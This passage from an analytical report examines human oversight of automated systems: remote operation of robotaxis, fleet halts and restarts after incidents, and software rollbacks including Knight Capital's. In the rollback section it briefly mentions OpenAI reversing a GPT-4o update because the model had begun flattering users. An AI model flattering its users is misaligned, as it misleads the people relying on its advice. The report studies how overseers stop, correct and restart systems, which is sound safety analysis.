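If an agent did send the car forward, this case is more worrying than the school bus case, because the software would have followed bad advice that it was equipped to reject. Driverless cars routinely read traffic lights for themselves. The collision avoidance apparently worked as designed, but it only prevents contact, so it couldn't protect a rider who fell while braking for a car that shouldn't have been in the intersection.

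### Tesla's crashes under remote control

When a person drives a vehicle remotely, their mistakes directly affect how it moves. Of the seven companies, only Tesla says its staff take direct control of cars in service. Its first two crashes under remote control became public in May 2026, when it stopped redacting the descriptions in its crash reports, and a third followed within weeks.

| Date and place | What the car hit | Speed | Who was in the car | Reported injuries |
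|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | A metal fence, after mounting a curb | 8 mph | A safety monitor | Minor injuries to the monitor |
| January 2026, Austin | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph | A safety monitor, no passengers | None |
| May 2026, Houston | A hidden tree stump | 2 mph | No passengers | None |

In the first crash, the car had stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't move forward, so the safety monitor riding along to watch the system asked for remote help. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* quotes Tesla's report that the remote driver "gradually increased vehicle speed" and turned left, toward the other side of the street. The car went over the curb and into the fence. The monitor did not go to the hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

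In the second case, the monitor wanted help with navigation. The remote driver took over the stopped car, drove straight ahead and scraped the front left fender and tire on the barricade, according to the federal record reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026). The record gives the time as 3:44 a.m., so the remote driver was relying on cameras at night.

The Houston car had stopped on a dead-end residential road in mid-afternoon. According to Tesla's account in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), the car "entered a grassy slope" during the remote recovery, and the operator kept driving until it hit the stump.

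The count of these crashes has since risen to five. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) reported two new filings in October. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the federal data published on November 24, also counts five and puts Tesla at fault in all of them. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself before the remote driver took over. The fifth report gives no reason for the takeover.

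The filings are easy to misread. Tesla told NHTSA that its automated driving system was engaged in all five crashes, although the narratives describe a person driving. In two of the five reports, Tesla also did not identify a remote operator in the field for operator type. One is the barricade crash, where the operator is listed as "None". The other must be the fence crash, because Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* says the stump crash was the first that Tesla coded as remote. A researcher who filtered the database by operator type would find only three of the crashes and miss the only one of the first three that hurt someone.

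Tesla calls remote driving a last resort in its letter to Senator Markey, which is hard to reconcile with the first two crashes. Each car had a safety monitor on board who could presumably have moved to the driver's seat and driven with a full view of the street. Perhaps Tesla's rules didn't allow this, or perhaps the company wanted to practice remote recovery while someone was there to watch. Either reason would be understandable in a new service, but remote driving would then be a last resort only among the options available to the remote worker.

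The crashes also bear on whether cars reject bad commands. In its letter, Tesla says remote actions take place within a "safety envelope". Some of the requirements it lists are that the car starts from a standstill, its speed and acceleration are limited, the connection is good enough and the vehicle's systems are healthy. The list doesn't include a clear path. A driverless car's own software should detect a metal fence or a construction barricade, yet the cars hit both at close to the speeds the operators were allowed to use. Either the software wasn't checking for obstacles while a person drove, or it failed to stop the car in time.

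### Five crashes out of how many takeovers

Companies file these reports only after a crash, so every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, as Lambert's article says. This is not evidence of how risky remote takeovers are.

Calculating a crash rate requires the number of times Tesla's staff took control, which the company won't publish. If they took control 500 times, one takeover in 100 ended in a crash, but if they did so 50,000 times, it was one in 10,000. Most people would want to shut down an operation with the first rate and would see little wrong with one that had the second.

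The published numbers allow a rough comparison of crashes per mile between remote drivers and the software. Motorhead counts 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, five of them (about 12%) under remote control. Remote drivers therefore crashed more often per mile than the software did, unless they covered at least 12% of the fleet's miles. They almost certainly covered far less, since Tesla says they drive rarely, briefly and at no more than 10 mph.

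This isn't quite fair to the remote drivers, because they take over cars that are already stuck, often right next to the obstacle, while the software drives all the easy miles. A human at the wheel would also hit more things per mile backing out of a tight driveway than on the open road. Whether to allow remote driving depends on how it compares with other ways of recovering the same stuck cars, such as sending an employee to drive them out, and nobody outside Tesla has any data on that.

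Motorhead also points out that none of the more than 2,700 crash reports Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describes a remote operator driving. This is to be expected, because the companies don't drive their cars remotely. They have avoided one kind of error, but the reports don't show that their agents' advice is safe. The report on the San Francisco moped, for example, would look the same whether or not an agent had told the car to go.

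### What latency explains

Critics of remote operation often blame the delay on the network. Markey's office asked the companies for average and worst-case figures and got these, all for one direction of travel:

| Company | Reported delay in milliseconds | Does its staff drive cars remotely? |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst | No |
| Waymo | 150 from US centers, 250 from abroad | No, apart from a recovery tool it has used only in training |
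| Nuro | 200 | No |
| Motional | 300 from car to agent, 80 back | No |
| Zoox | 333 at worst | No |
| Aurora | Not given | No |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |

The office cites research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no study or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance. The only company whose staff drive cars remotely is one of the two that gave no figure.

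Motional's numbers can stand in for Tesla's to show the size of the effect. Suppose something appears in front of a car under remote control. The video takes 300 milliseconds to reach the remote driver, who needs one second to react, and the brake command takes 80 milliseconds to get back. The car keeps moving for 1.38 seconds before it starts to brake. At 10 mph, or 4.47 meters per second, it covers

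4.47 × (0.3 + 1 + 0.08) = 6.2 meters,

which is a good deal more than the length of a typical car. At 2 mph it covers 1.2 meters. A driver sitting in the car, with the same reaction time and no network delay, would cover 4.5 meters at 10 mph and 0.9 at 2 mph. So the network adds 1.7 meters at the higher speed and about 0.3 at the lower, and human reaction time accounts for most of the rest. Braking adds a little more in each case, perhaps two meters at 10 mph on a dry road and less than 10 centimeters at 2 mph.

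An extra 1.7 meters could easily matter if a child ran out, but it matters much less for a fence, which stands still and should be visible to a remote driver with a decent picture from well beyond 6 meters. Delay might have contributed to the fence crash in another way, by making the car harder to steer. Someone driving on delayed video corrects for where the car was a moment ago, sees no immediate response, and may turn the wheel too far. Tesla hasn't published the steering data or the delay, so this is only a possibility. Poor visibility at night seems at least as likely to explain the barricade crash.

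The stump crash, by contrast, happened because the operator lacked information that no camera on the car could collect. Tesla says the stump was hidden, so the operator could not have seen it on live video any more than on video 300 milliseconds old. The car was moving at 2 mph and could have stopped within about 1.3 meters if the operator had seen a reason to stop. An employee at the scene could have walked across the grass before driving over it.

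Markey's office also suggested that a slow connection may have given the agent in Austin outdated information. On the present evidence, this is unlikely. The network delay is normally a fraction of a second. The car had already stopped for the bus when it asked its question, and the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so even a picture several seconds old would probably have shown the same signals. Only a feed frozen for much longer would explain the answer, and nobody has reported one.

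The few seconds an agent takes to reply could still matter at another bus stop. If the bus driver switched on the red lights just after the agent looked, the car would have to detect the change itself, which it could do only if its software recognized the signals.

### Moving a stuck car

Despite these crashes, there is a good argument for remote driving. A car stopped in a fast lane is in danger of being hit from behind, and it may take a long time for anyone to reach it. Tesla says remote driving lets it promptly move a vehicle in a "compromising position" without waiting for a first responder or a field representative. Passengers benefit too, since they might otherwise have to sit in live traffic or climb out into it.

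Advice from a remote agent is often enough. In Santa Monica, the agent's directions got the Waymo car out of the travel lane where it had stopped, according to the NTSB. The car's own software did the driving and could detect people while the car moved. A person has to drive the car remotely when the software can't or doesn't follow the advice, and the car may then be moving without that protection.

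Waymo has built a tool for this situation with much tighter limits than Tesla's.

| | Tesla | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Moving a car when other remote options have failed | Getting a stopped car from the adjacent lane of a high-speed road fully onto the shoulder |
| Top speed | 10 mph | 2 mph |
| Steering | The remote driver steers | Fixed steering angles, for a short distance |
| Use outside training | Yes, with five reported crashes | None as of February 2026 |

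Driving at the lower speed adds little time. A car that has to travel 15 meters to reach the shoulder needs about 17 seconds at 2 mph and a little over 3 seconds at 10 mph. That difference is trivial when the alternative is waiting for a tow truck, although it could be decisive on a railroad crossing. Speed has a much bigger effect on the damage, because the energy of a collision rises with the square of speed, so a car carries 25 times as much energy at 10 mph as at 2. At Waymo's 2 mph limit, the fence crash would have involved a sixteenth of the energy it did at 8 mph, and the monitor would probably have been unhurt.

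Waymo's clean record with its tool doesn't prove much, because nobody has used the tool on a real road. A 2 mph limit wouldn't have prevented the Houston crash, because the car was already going that slowly, though the low speed did keep the damage small.

The benefit of remote recovery also depends heavily on where the car is stuck. On a freeway, every minute of waiting brings a real risk of a serious crash, so an overseer could reasonably accept a fair chance of scraping a guardrail to get the car out of the lane. None of the three Tesla crashes described above began on a freeway. One car was at the side of a street, and another had stopped on a street with an employee aboard. The Houston car was empty on a dead-end road, where it could probably have waited for someone to come and check the grass.

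## Stopping a fleet and starting it again

The Houston car could have waited for help because nobody needed the road it was on, but a stopped car is often in someone's way. According to The Austin Chronicle, a fire battalion chief told council members that in October 2025 a Waymo car entered a fire scene in Austin, backed over a hose and was stuck there once the hose filled with pressurized water. Software can also be stopped at a bad moment. If an overseer halts an AI agent halfway through moving a company's customer records, some may end up in the old database, some in the new one and a few in neither.

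A car stopped in a busy lane can still be in a minimal risk condition, and Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car that pauses in active traffic where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs in level 3, where a human has to be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the vehicle handles its own failures.

When many cars stop for the same reason, they block one another, and they all need the same few people to get them moving.

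### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the software sometimes sent a remote agent a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the reply.

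Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi services. The city replied two weeks later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two documents give this sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals are out, and Waymo's cars cross them without much trouble |
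| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts sending cars back to the depot because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out for Natoma and 7th Streets. A disabled Waymo car blocks it on the way, and it arrives 40 minutes late |
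| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters head to a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units. At 5:53 a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of driverless cars in the way than at any other time that day |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to go and move the car. The city calculates that there were up to 64 of these retrievals, and SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63.

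Waymo points out that ordinary traffic caused some of the 1,593 stops, and that some of the retrieved cars were already parked out of the way. But the 96% figure doesn't account for how long each stop lasted, and a stuck Waymo held up one city transit vehicle for 41 minutes. According to SFCTA, the company declined at a March 2026 hearing to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

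Waymo had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its service was new, and says it worked well in smaller outages. The step presumably prevented some mistakes, since a car that misjudges a dark intersection can hit someone. But Waymo hasn't published how often agents told cars to wait. If agents nearly always told them to go ahead, the cars would have done about as well without the confirmation step, and it was the main thing delaying them.

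### How a backlog grows

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, two months after the blackout. If all 70 were answering San Francisco's cars and each request took 30 seconds, they would clear 140 requests a minute. If 200 arrived every minute, the queue would grow by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests would be waiting, and the newest would wait 600/140, or 4.3 minutes, before an agent looked at it. The 30 seconds and the 200 arrivals are assumptions, because Waymo publishes neither number.

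More generally, if a requests arrive per minute and agents can clear s, the wait after t minutes of overload is

(a/s − 1) × t.

| Requests per minute | Queue after ten minutes | Wait before an agent looks at the newest request |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 150 | 100 | 43 seconds |
| 170 | 300 | 2.1 minutes |
| 200 | 600 | 4.3 minutes |

The wait barely changes until requests exceed the agents' capacity, and then it keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. This would explain how Waymo's cars could get through the afternoon without much trouble and then get stuck within the hour. The queue also remains for a while after the overload ends. If arrivals drop from 200 a minute to 100, the backlog shrinks by only 40 requests a minute, so the agents need another 15 minutes to clear the 600 waiting.

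This simple model holds only for a short time. A car waiting at an intersection doesn't reach the next one and send another request, so requests slow down as more cars get stuck. A queue of 600 would already include nearly three quarters of the 829 cars.

The assumed 200 requests a minute is also probably too high for that evening. If each crossing produced one request, that rate would account for all 7,000 of the day's crossings in 35 minutes. So either cars sent several requests from the same intersection, or the agents were clearing far fewer than 140 requests a minute.

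The second is easy to imagine. Agents also had to deal with cars in other cities, and each can take only the types of request they are certified for. A gridlocked intersection at night also takes longer to judge than a clear one. If 20 agents were available and each request took a minute, 30 requests a minute would produce a five-minute wait after ten minutes.

The network may also have been part of the problem. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular link between the cars and the agents. LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* quotes a company email saying that the outage's "impact on local connectivity" had delayed some confirmations. Waymo's later filing mentions only the volume of requests. The cause matters because hiring more agents would not help a car that can't connect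 to them.

Smith also suggests that companies may manage these queues badly. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. If agents take requests in order of arrival, they may clear a car that is stuck behind another still waiting for an answer.

Waymo says in its letter to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that it tracks requests by city, time of day and expected mileage so that it has enough agents. This works when cars need help independently of one another. If 3,000 cars each sent a request every half hour at unrelated moments, agents would receive about 100 a minute and hardly ever more than 140. A blackout makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once, and the usual averages are little help in predicting such a surge. Rivers (2026) also reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November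 2026. Keeping the February ratio of agents to cars would take about 105 agents.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers were best able to tell Waymo which cars to move first, because they knew which ones were blocking ambulances and fire engines, and the cars' telemetry might not have shown this. The mayor eventually got through by calling Waymo's chief executive.

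### Pausing the service

Waymo's suspension of service very likely helped, because without it more cars would have kept arriving at dark signals. Most of the city's reports came in after the suspension. Some cars may have parked badly when Waymo told them to pull over and park, which could explain some of those reports. But the queue from the previous hour would have taken time to clear anyway, since ending new trips does nothing for a car already waiting at a dark signal, and people tend to report a stuck car only after it has been there for a while.

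The better criticism of the suspension is that it came late. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend service after the requests surged, and its cars had been getting in firefighters' way since 2:20. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems fair about the timing, but the rule that made the cars wait for a human was also part of the system's design, and a quicker manager would still have had to work around it.

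Waymo had a reason to delay. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company's incident response manager told the March hearing that it didn't cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Putting riders out in a blacked-out neighborhood can also be dangerous. But Waymo could have stopped accepting new riders sooner without ending anyone's trip, and it hasn't explained why it didn't.

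Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context, so they ask for confirmation less often. The second change replaces many individual confirmations with one decision about the whole region. That should get rid of most of the queue, but if someone marks the wrong region, every car in it receives the same bad information.

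The company acted earlier when a storm flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026. It had reduced its fleet in advance and paused service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Two cars still got stuck in San Francisco, one of them blocking traffic at a flooded intersection. Because the storm was forecast, the pause is better evidence of Waymo's willingness to stop service than of how fast it can react to an unexpected event such as a substation fire.

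### The shooting in Austin

The car that blocked an ambulance after the mass shooting in Austin on March 1, 2026, stopped without an order from an overseer. Remote staff still had two chances to limit the harm, by keeping cars away from the area and by getting the stuck ones moving.

The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped across Nueces Street while attempting a U-turn, with an ambulance behind it. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reconstructs what followed from a bystander's video. A police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the recording and scanned a code on the car to contact Waymo. He took about 30 more seconds to get in and nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and move the car into a parking garage. The ambulance had meanwhile found another route. Waymo says the episode lasted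 under three minutes.

Robert Luckritz, head of the local emergency medical service, said the next day that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes", according to CBS News. His claim about outcomes is believable because other crews were already treating the wounded when the car stopped. A spokesperson for the service says in Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026) that the car interfered with access for one ambulance.

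A second blockage became public at a council committee meeting in late April. Minutes after the first blockage, firefighters setting up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymo cars lined up at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, with ambulances stuck behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars through for several minutes, while the traffic light cycled several times. The cars moved only after responders contacted remote assistance. The officials' reassurance about patients concerned the car on Nueces Street and doesn't clearly cover the second blockage.

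City staff expect companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet from a major emergency. An emergency medical commander told the committee that the zone that night was "significantly smaller". Fox 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* reports council member Paige Ellis saying that the zone took effect half an hour after the dispatchers' request to stay clear. Waymo replies that it set up initial zones as soon as it heard from the city and expanded them as it learned more. Both accounts could be roughly true if the first zones were too small to matter and the larger one came half an hour later.

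A zone set up promptly would probably have kept most of these cars away. It would have helped less with cars already inside, which would still have had to turn around or drive out through streets full of police cars and ambulances.

Waymo's cars at Sixth and Guadalupe wouldn't go when people waved them on. Rivers reports that the company recalled its whole fleet in November 2026 because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

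### Baidu's halt in Wuhan

In San Francisco the cars got stuck one after another, but in Wuhan, China, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped all over the city on March 31, 2026. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the stoppages began at 8:57 p.m. and that a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. No report says that a person ordered the halt, but an overseer who told a whole fleet to stop at once could easily produce the same result.

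A traffic police officer said in a video described by GDN Online that at least 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in Wuhan. The service has more than 1,000 there. Some stopped in the middle of an expressway. One passenger, a man named Lu, spent nearly two hours in a car on the Third Ring Road with large trucks speeding past on both sides, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The car's emergency line repeatedly disconnected his calls. The doors opened, but some riders didn't dare step out into the traffic.

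Police reported no injuries. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind, so the lack of injuries was partly luck.

Stopping when something fails is a sensible rule for one car on a quiet street. The problem in Wuhan was that the cars seem to have followed this rule wherever they were. Someone about to stop a fleet would want to know how many cars are on fast roads and how many have people in them, and to let those cars reach an exit first if they can still drive safely. Cars with faulty steering or brakes may have to stop where they are.

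### Starting again after a crash

Companies face heavy pressure to get stopped cars out of the road. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, suggests that criticism of earlier traffic blockages may have influenced how Cruise programmed its cars to behave after a collision. On October 2, 2023, at 9:29 p.m., a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Koopman assembled this timeline from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

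| Seconds after impact | What the Cruise car did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hit the woman at 18.6 mph. Its software took this for a side impact |
| 0.23 | Ran over her with its left front wheel |
| 1.78 | Came to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | Started to pull over, dragging her along |
| Within 5 | Connected to remote staff in Arizona by video and audio |
| 5.8 | Began to slow down because a wheel was slipping against her legs |
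| 8.8 | Stopped for good |

It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph, and could have gone as far as 100 feet if the wheel hadn't slipped. She was severely injured.

The car restarted itself a twentieth of a second after stopping, to reach what its designers considered a safer position. No overseer ordered this, so it wasn't a forced resumption. The remote staff connected just a few seconds before the final stop, so even with a stop button, which Koopman's account doesn't mention, they could have prevented only the last part of the dragging.

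If the car had stayed put, the remote staff could probably have prevented all of it. They saw the woman land on the hood and could "see and hear the bumps", and a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. But the car had already started to pull over by the time they connected.

In the Santa Monica crash of January 23, 2026, a remote agent called 911 before moving the car, which was a safer order of events. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reports that a Waymo car doing 17 mph braked and hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles. She fell, got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane, and some time after the 911 call the agent directed it to the curb farther up the street. In the Cruise crash, a bystander called 911, and Koopman found no sign that anybody working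 for Cruise had.

But the remote agent doesn't deserve credit for the whole difference. The girl was standing on the sidewalk, so the car would probably have hurt nobody even if it had pulled over at once. The NTSB doesn't say what the agent checked before moving the car, or how long "later" was. The Santa Monica crash shows that a car can wait for a person after a crash without causing serious traffic problems, but not whether an agent would notice somebody under the car.

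Waymo's cars may not always wait for an operator, either. Waymo told Markey's office in a letter that a collision alert should reach its operators in about 100 milliseconds, and that the software "is designed to pull over with or without this confirmation". Taken literally, this would allow the sequence that injured the woman in San Francisco. Waymo may have safeguards not mentioned in the letter, such as a check for people near or under the car. The Santa Monica car did stay put until it got directions. Waymo doesn't explain why in the letter, and a regulator should ask.

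Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote assistance after any detected collision. Waiting does little harm on a city street, but on a freeway it may sometimes be better to move at once, for instance after a light knock from another car with no pedestrian nearby. The wait also has to be short in practice. If crash alerts joined the same queue as questions about dark traffic lights, a collision during a blackout could leave a car and an injured person in the road for many minutes before a remote assistant looked.

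### Restarting only in sight

Factory engineers have had to deal with a similar problem. When somebody opens a gate or steps through a light beam and a machine stops, a worker has to reset the safety system before it can run again. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, sets rules for that reset. A summary from PLCnext, an industrial control platform, gives the main ones:

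- A person resets the system deliberately, using a separate manual device.
- All the safety functions and protective equipment are working.
- The reset doesn't itself cause movement or any other hazard.
- The person has an unlimited view of the zone where the machine operates.

The system responds when the worker releases the button, so a jammed button can't keep resetting it. A manual from the sensor maker SICK, hosted on ManualsHive, also requires the button to be outside the hazardous area and to comply with EN 60204, the European version of IEC 60204-1. Under that standard, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, releasing an emergency stop likewise permits a restart but doesn't begin one.

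Starting a factory machine takes two steps. Someone checks and resets it, and then someone gives a separate command to start, in some workplaces after a warning signal. The Cruise car had no such separation between the two steps. An agent's answer to a Waymo car at a dark intersection is closer to the factory rule, because it only gives permission and the software still decides when to move. A remote driver who presses the accelerator takes both steps at once.

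Seeing the whole space before a restart is harder to carry over to a fleet, because a person in Arizona can't look under a car in San Francisco. Factories have this problem too. Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely* acknowledges that seeing the whole space isn't always realistic, and in those cases the standard requires a special procedure. In some plants, for example, a worker has to walk through the area and press a second button inside it before anyone can reset from outside.

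According to HMS Networks, the European Union's new machinery regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless warehouse trucks, to let a supervisor receive information about the machine remotely. The Cruise case gives a fair idea of what that information would have to include for a robotaxi after a crash.

A remote worker needs a current picture that covers the whole time since the impact. The Cruise car sent a three-second clip of the collision within seconds and a 14-second clip about three minutes later. Neither showed the car dragging the woman it had hit. A worker relying on those clips would have known that the car had hit her but not where she was.

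The overseer also needs to account for everyone who was near the car before the crash. The Cruise software had lost track of a pedestrian who was by then under the car, so a clear road ahead isn't enough to show that moving is safe. Koopman says the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who might be under the vehicle, should be unambiguous before it moves. Software could list each person it was tracking just before the impact and prompt the agent to find them. The car should stay where it is until everyone on the list has been found.

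Cameras sometimes can't show whether a car is safe to move, because a body or a bumper can hide what is behind it. Someone at the scene then has to look. After the Cruise crash, emergency responders arrived within eight minutes and used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it still. Blocking a lane on a city street for eight minutes at night does little harm compared with dragging someone.

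An overseer restarting a whole fleet can't practically inspect every car this way, and shouldn't need to after an ordinary pause. The overseer mainly has to know whether the reason for the stop has gone. Waymo resumed service in San Francisco the day after the blackout began, except in areas that still had no power. That was a sensible precaution, though the city says outages and stuck cars continued on the following days.

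## Rollbacks that make a failure worse

Waymo presumably resumed service in San Francisco after the blackout with the same software as before. But an overseer who suspects a recent software change will usually roll it back, and this often works. On July 14, 2026, a routing change crowded ChatGPT's web traffic onto too few machines. Engineers reverted the change, and service recovered about 40 minutes after the trouble began, according to OpenAI (2026).

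A rollback can restore a system's code, its settings or, in an AI system, its weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Often it restores only a small part of the system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes two such repairs, neither of which involved the weights. In April 2026, after weeks of complaints that its programming assistant Claude Code was getting worse, the company restored the old default for how much the model reasons before answering and removed a recent instruction to keep replies short.

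Everything outside the restored part stays as the newer version left it.

| What stays changed | How this can cause trouble after a rollback |
|---|---|
| Stored data | The old code may be unable to read records that the new code saved |
| Messages already sent | Customers and other companies may have acted on them |
| Other machines' versions | Programs that engineers updated to match the new version may send the old one requests it misreads |
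| Users' habits | People may rely on a feature that has gone, or keep working around a fault that has gone |

OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update in 2025 because the model had begun to flatter its users, but the rollback couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice.

Engineers often call the version they return to the "last known good" version. It worked under earlier conditions, and a rollback assumes that it is still safe. That is usually true a few minutes after a change, but it becomes less certain as other programs, stored data and users change to fit the new version.

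An overseer planning a rollback may be right that there is a fault but badly wrong about r, the share of the loss that intervening prevents. If the old version makes the failure worse, r is negative, and the rollback does net harm even when the fault is certain.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-known example comes from Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed stocks. Its order router was ordinary automated software, not modern AI, but the same thing could happen to any system that runs on several machines. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

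The router took a customer's "parent" order and split it into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges. The failure took nine years to build up:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled a parent order. They didn't test Power Peg again.
3. From July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that would start on August 1. The new code replaced Power Peg and reused its flag, a yes/no marker that had once switched Power Peg on.
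4. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked.
5. On August 1, orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers processed them correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter to stop it.

While looking for the cause, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

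In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced over 4 million trades, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of stock in 74 others that it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

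The SEC doesn't say when the engineers removed the code or how many of the 212 orders went wrong afterwards, so nobody can work out the rollback's share of the loss from its figures. If the eight servers received equal numbers of orders, removing the code could have made orders go wrong up to eight times as fast.

The old software had run on all eight servers until late July without this trouble, presumably because no order carried the flag. On August 1, customers started sending orders that did, and those orders kept arriving after the engineers restored the old software.

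### What Knight's engineers could see

Starting at about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The SEC found that staff generally didn't review the emails when they came in, which is a little different from the common claim that they went unread. It also found that Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and that nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30 or used them afterwards to find the fault.

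The trading data wasn't much clearer. As soon as the market opened, managers saw a large volume of unwanted positions building up in one account. That account collected positions from several sources, so the managers couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from. The monitoring screen didn't display the account's $2 million limit, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff could see that something was seriously wrong, but not that one server was causing it.

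John Allspaw, a software operations engineer, argues in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* that the SEC's order can't explain the accident. The order lists things Knight failed to do, such as having a second technician check the installation. He thinks such a list describes events that didn't happen and leaves out why each decision made sense to the people involved, given their goals and what they knew. He also warns against judging decisions by their results, and asks whether Knight's precautions would look as careless if it had lost only $1,000. He asks, too, whether anyone should be surprised that engineers who noticed a problem just after installing new code rolled back to the last version that worked.

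He is right about that, but preventing the next accident also requires some counterfactuals. Anyone who recommends a display of each server's output is claiming that the display would have helped Knight's engineers find the eighth server.

The rollback is also easy to overlook. jrvarma.in's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* doesn't include it among the three failures it lists, which are leaving the unused code in place, not retesting it in 2005 and not checking the installation in 2012. It describes the second as the most serious. The SEC (2013) didn't mention the rollback either in its press release announcing Knight's $12 million penalty.

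### Whether the rollback was a reasonable bet

Let h be the chance that the new code is at fault, in which case removing it stops the losses. Otherwise, removing it spreads the fault from one server to eight and multiplies the losses by eight, until the engineers notice after m minutes and put the code back. If they left the servers alone, finding the true cause would take T minutes. The rollback saves money on average if

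hT > 7m(1 − h), or h > 7m / (T + 7m).

With T at 30 minutes, this gives:

| Minutes until engineers notice that the rollback made things worse | Chance needed that the new code is at fault |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 30 | 88% |

Knight's engineers had good reason to blame the new code, since the trouble began on the first morning it handled live orders for the program. They could understandably have estimated an 80% chance that the code was at fault, which would have justified trying a rollback if they could tell within five minutes whether it was working. But their monitoring screen was lagging during the incident, so they may not have been able to tell that quickly. The decision to roll back was probably more defensible than the monitoring.

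### Tesla's reversal of FSD Beta 10.3

In October 2021, Tesla rolled back a software release within about a day, and there is no sign that the older software caused trouble. The concern is that some cars lacked certain functions in the meantime.

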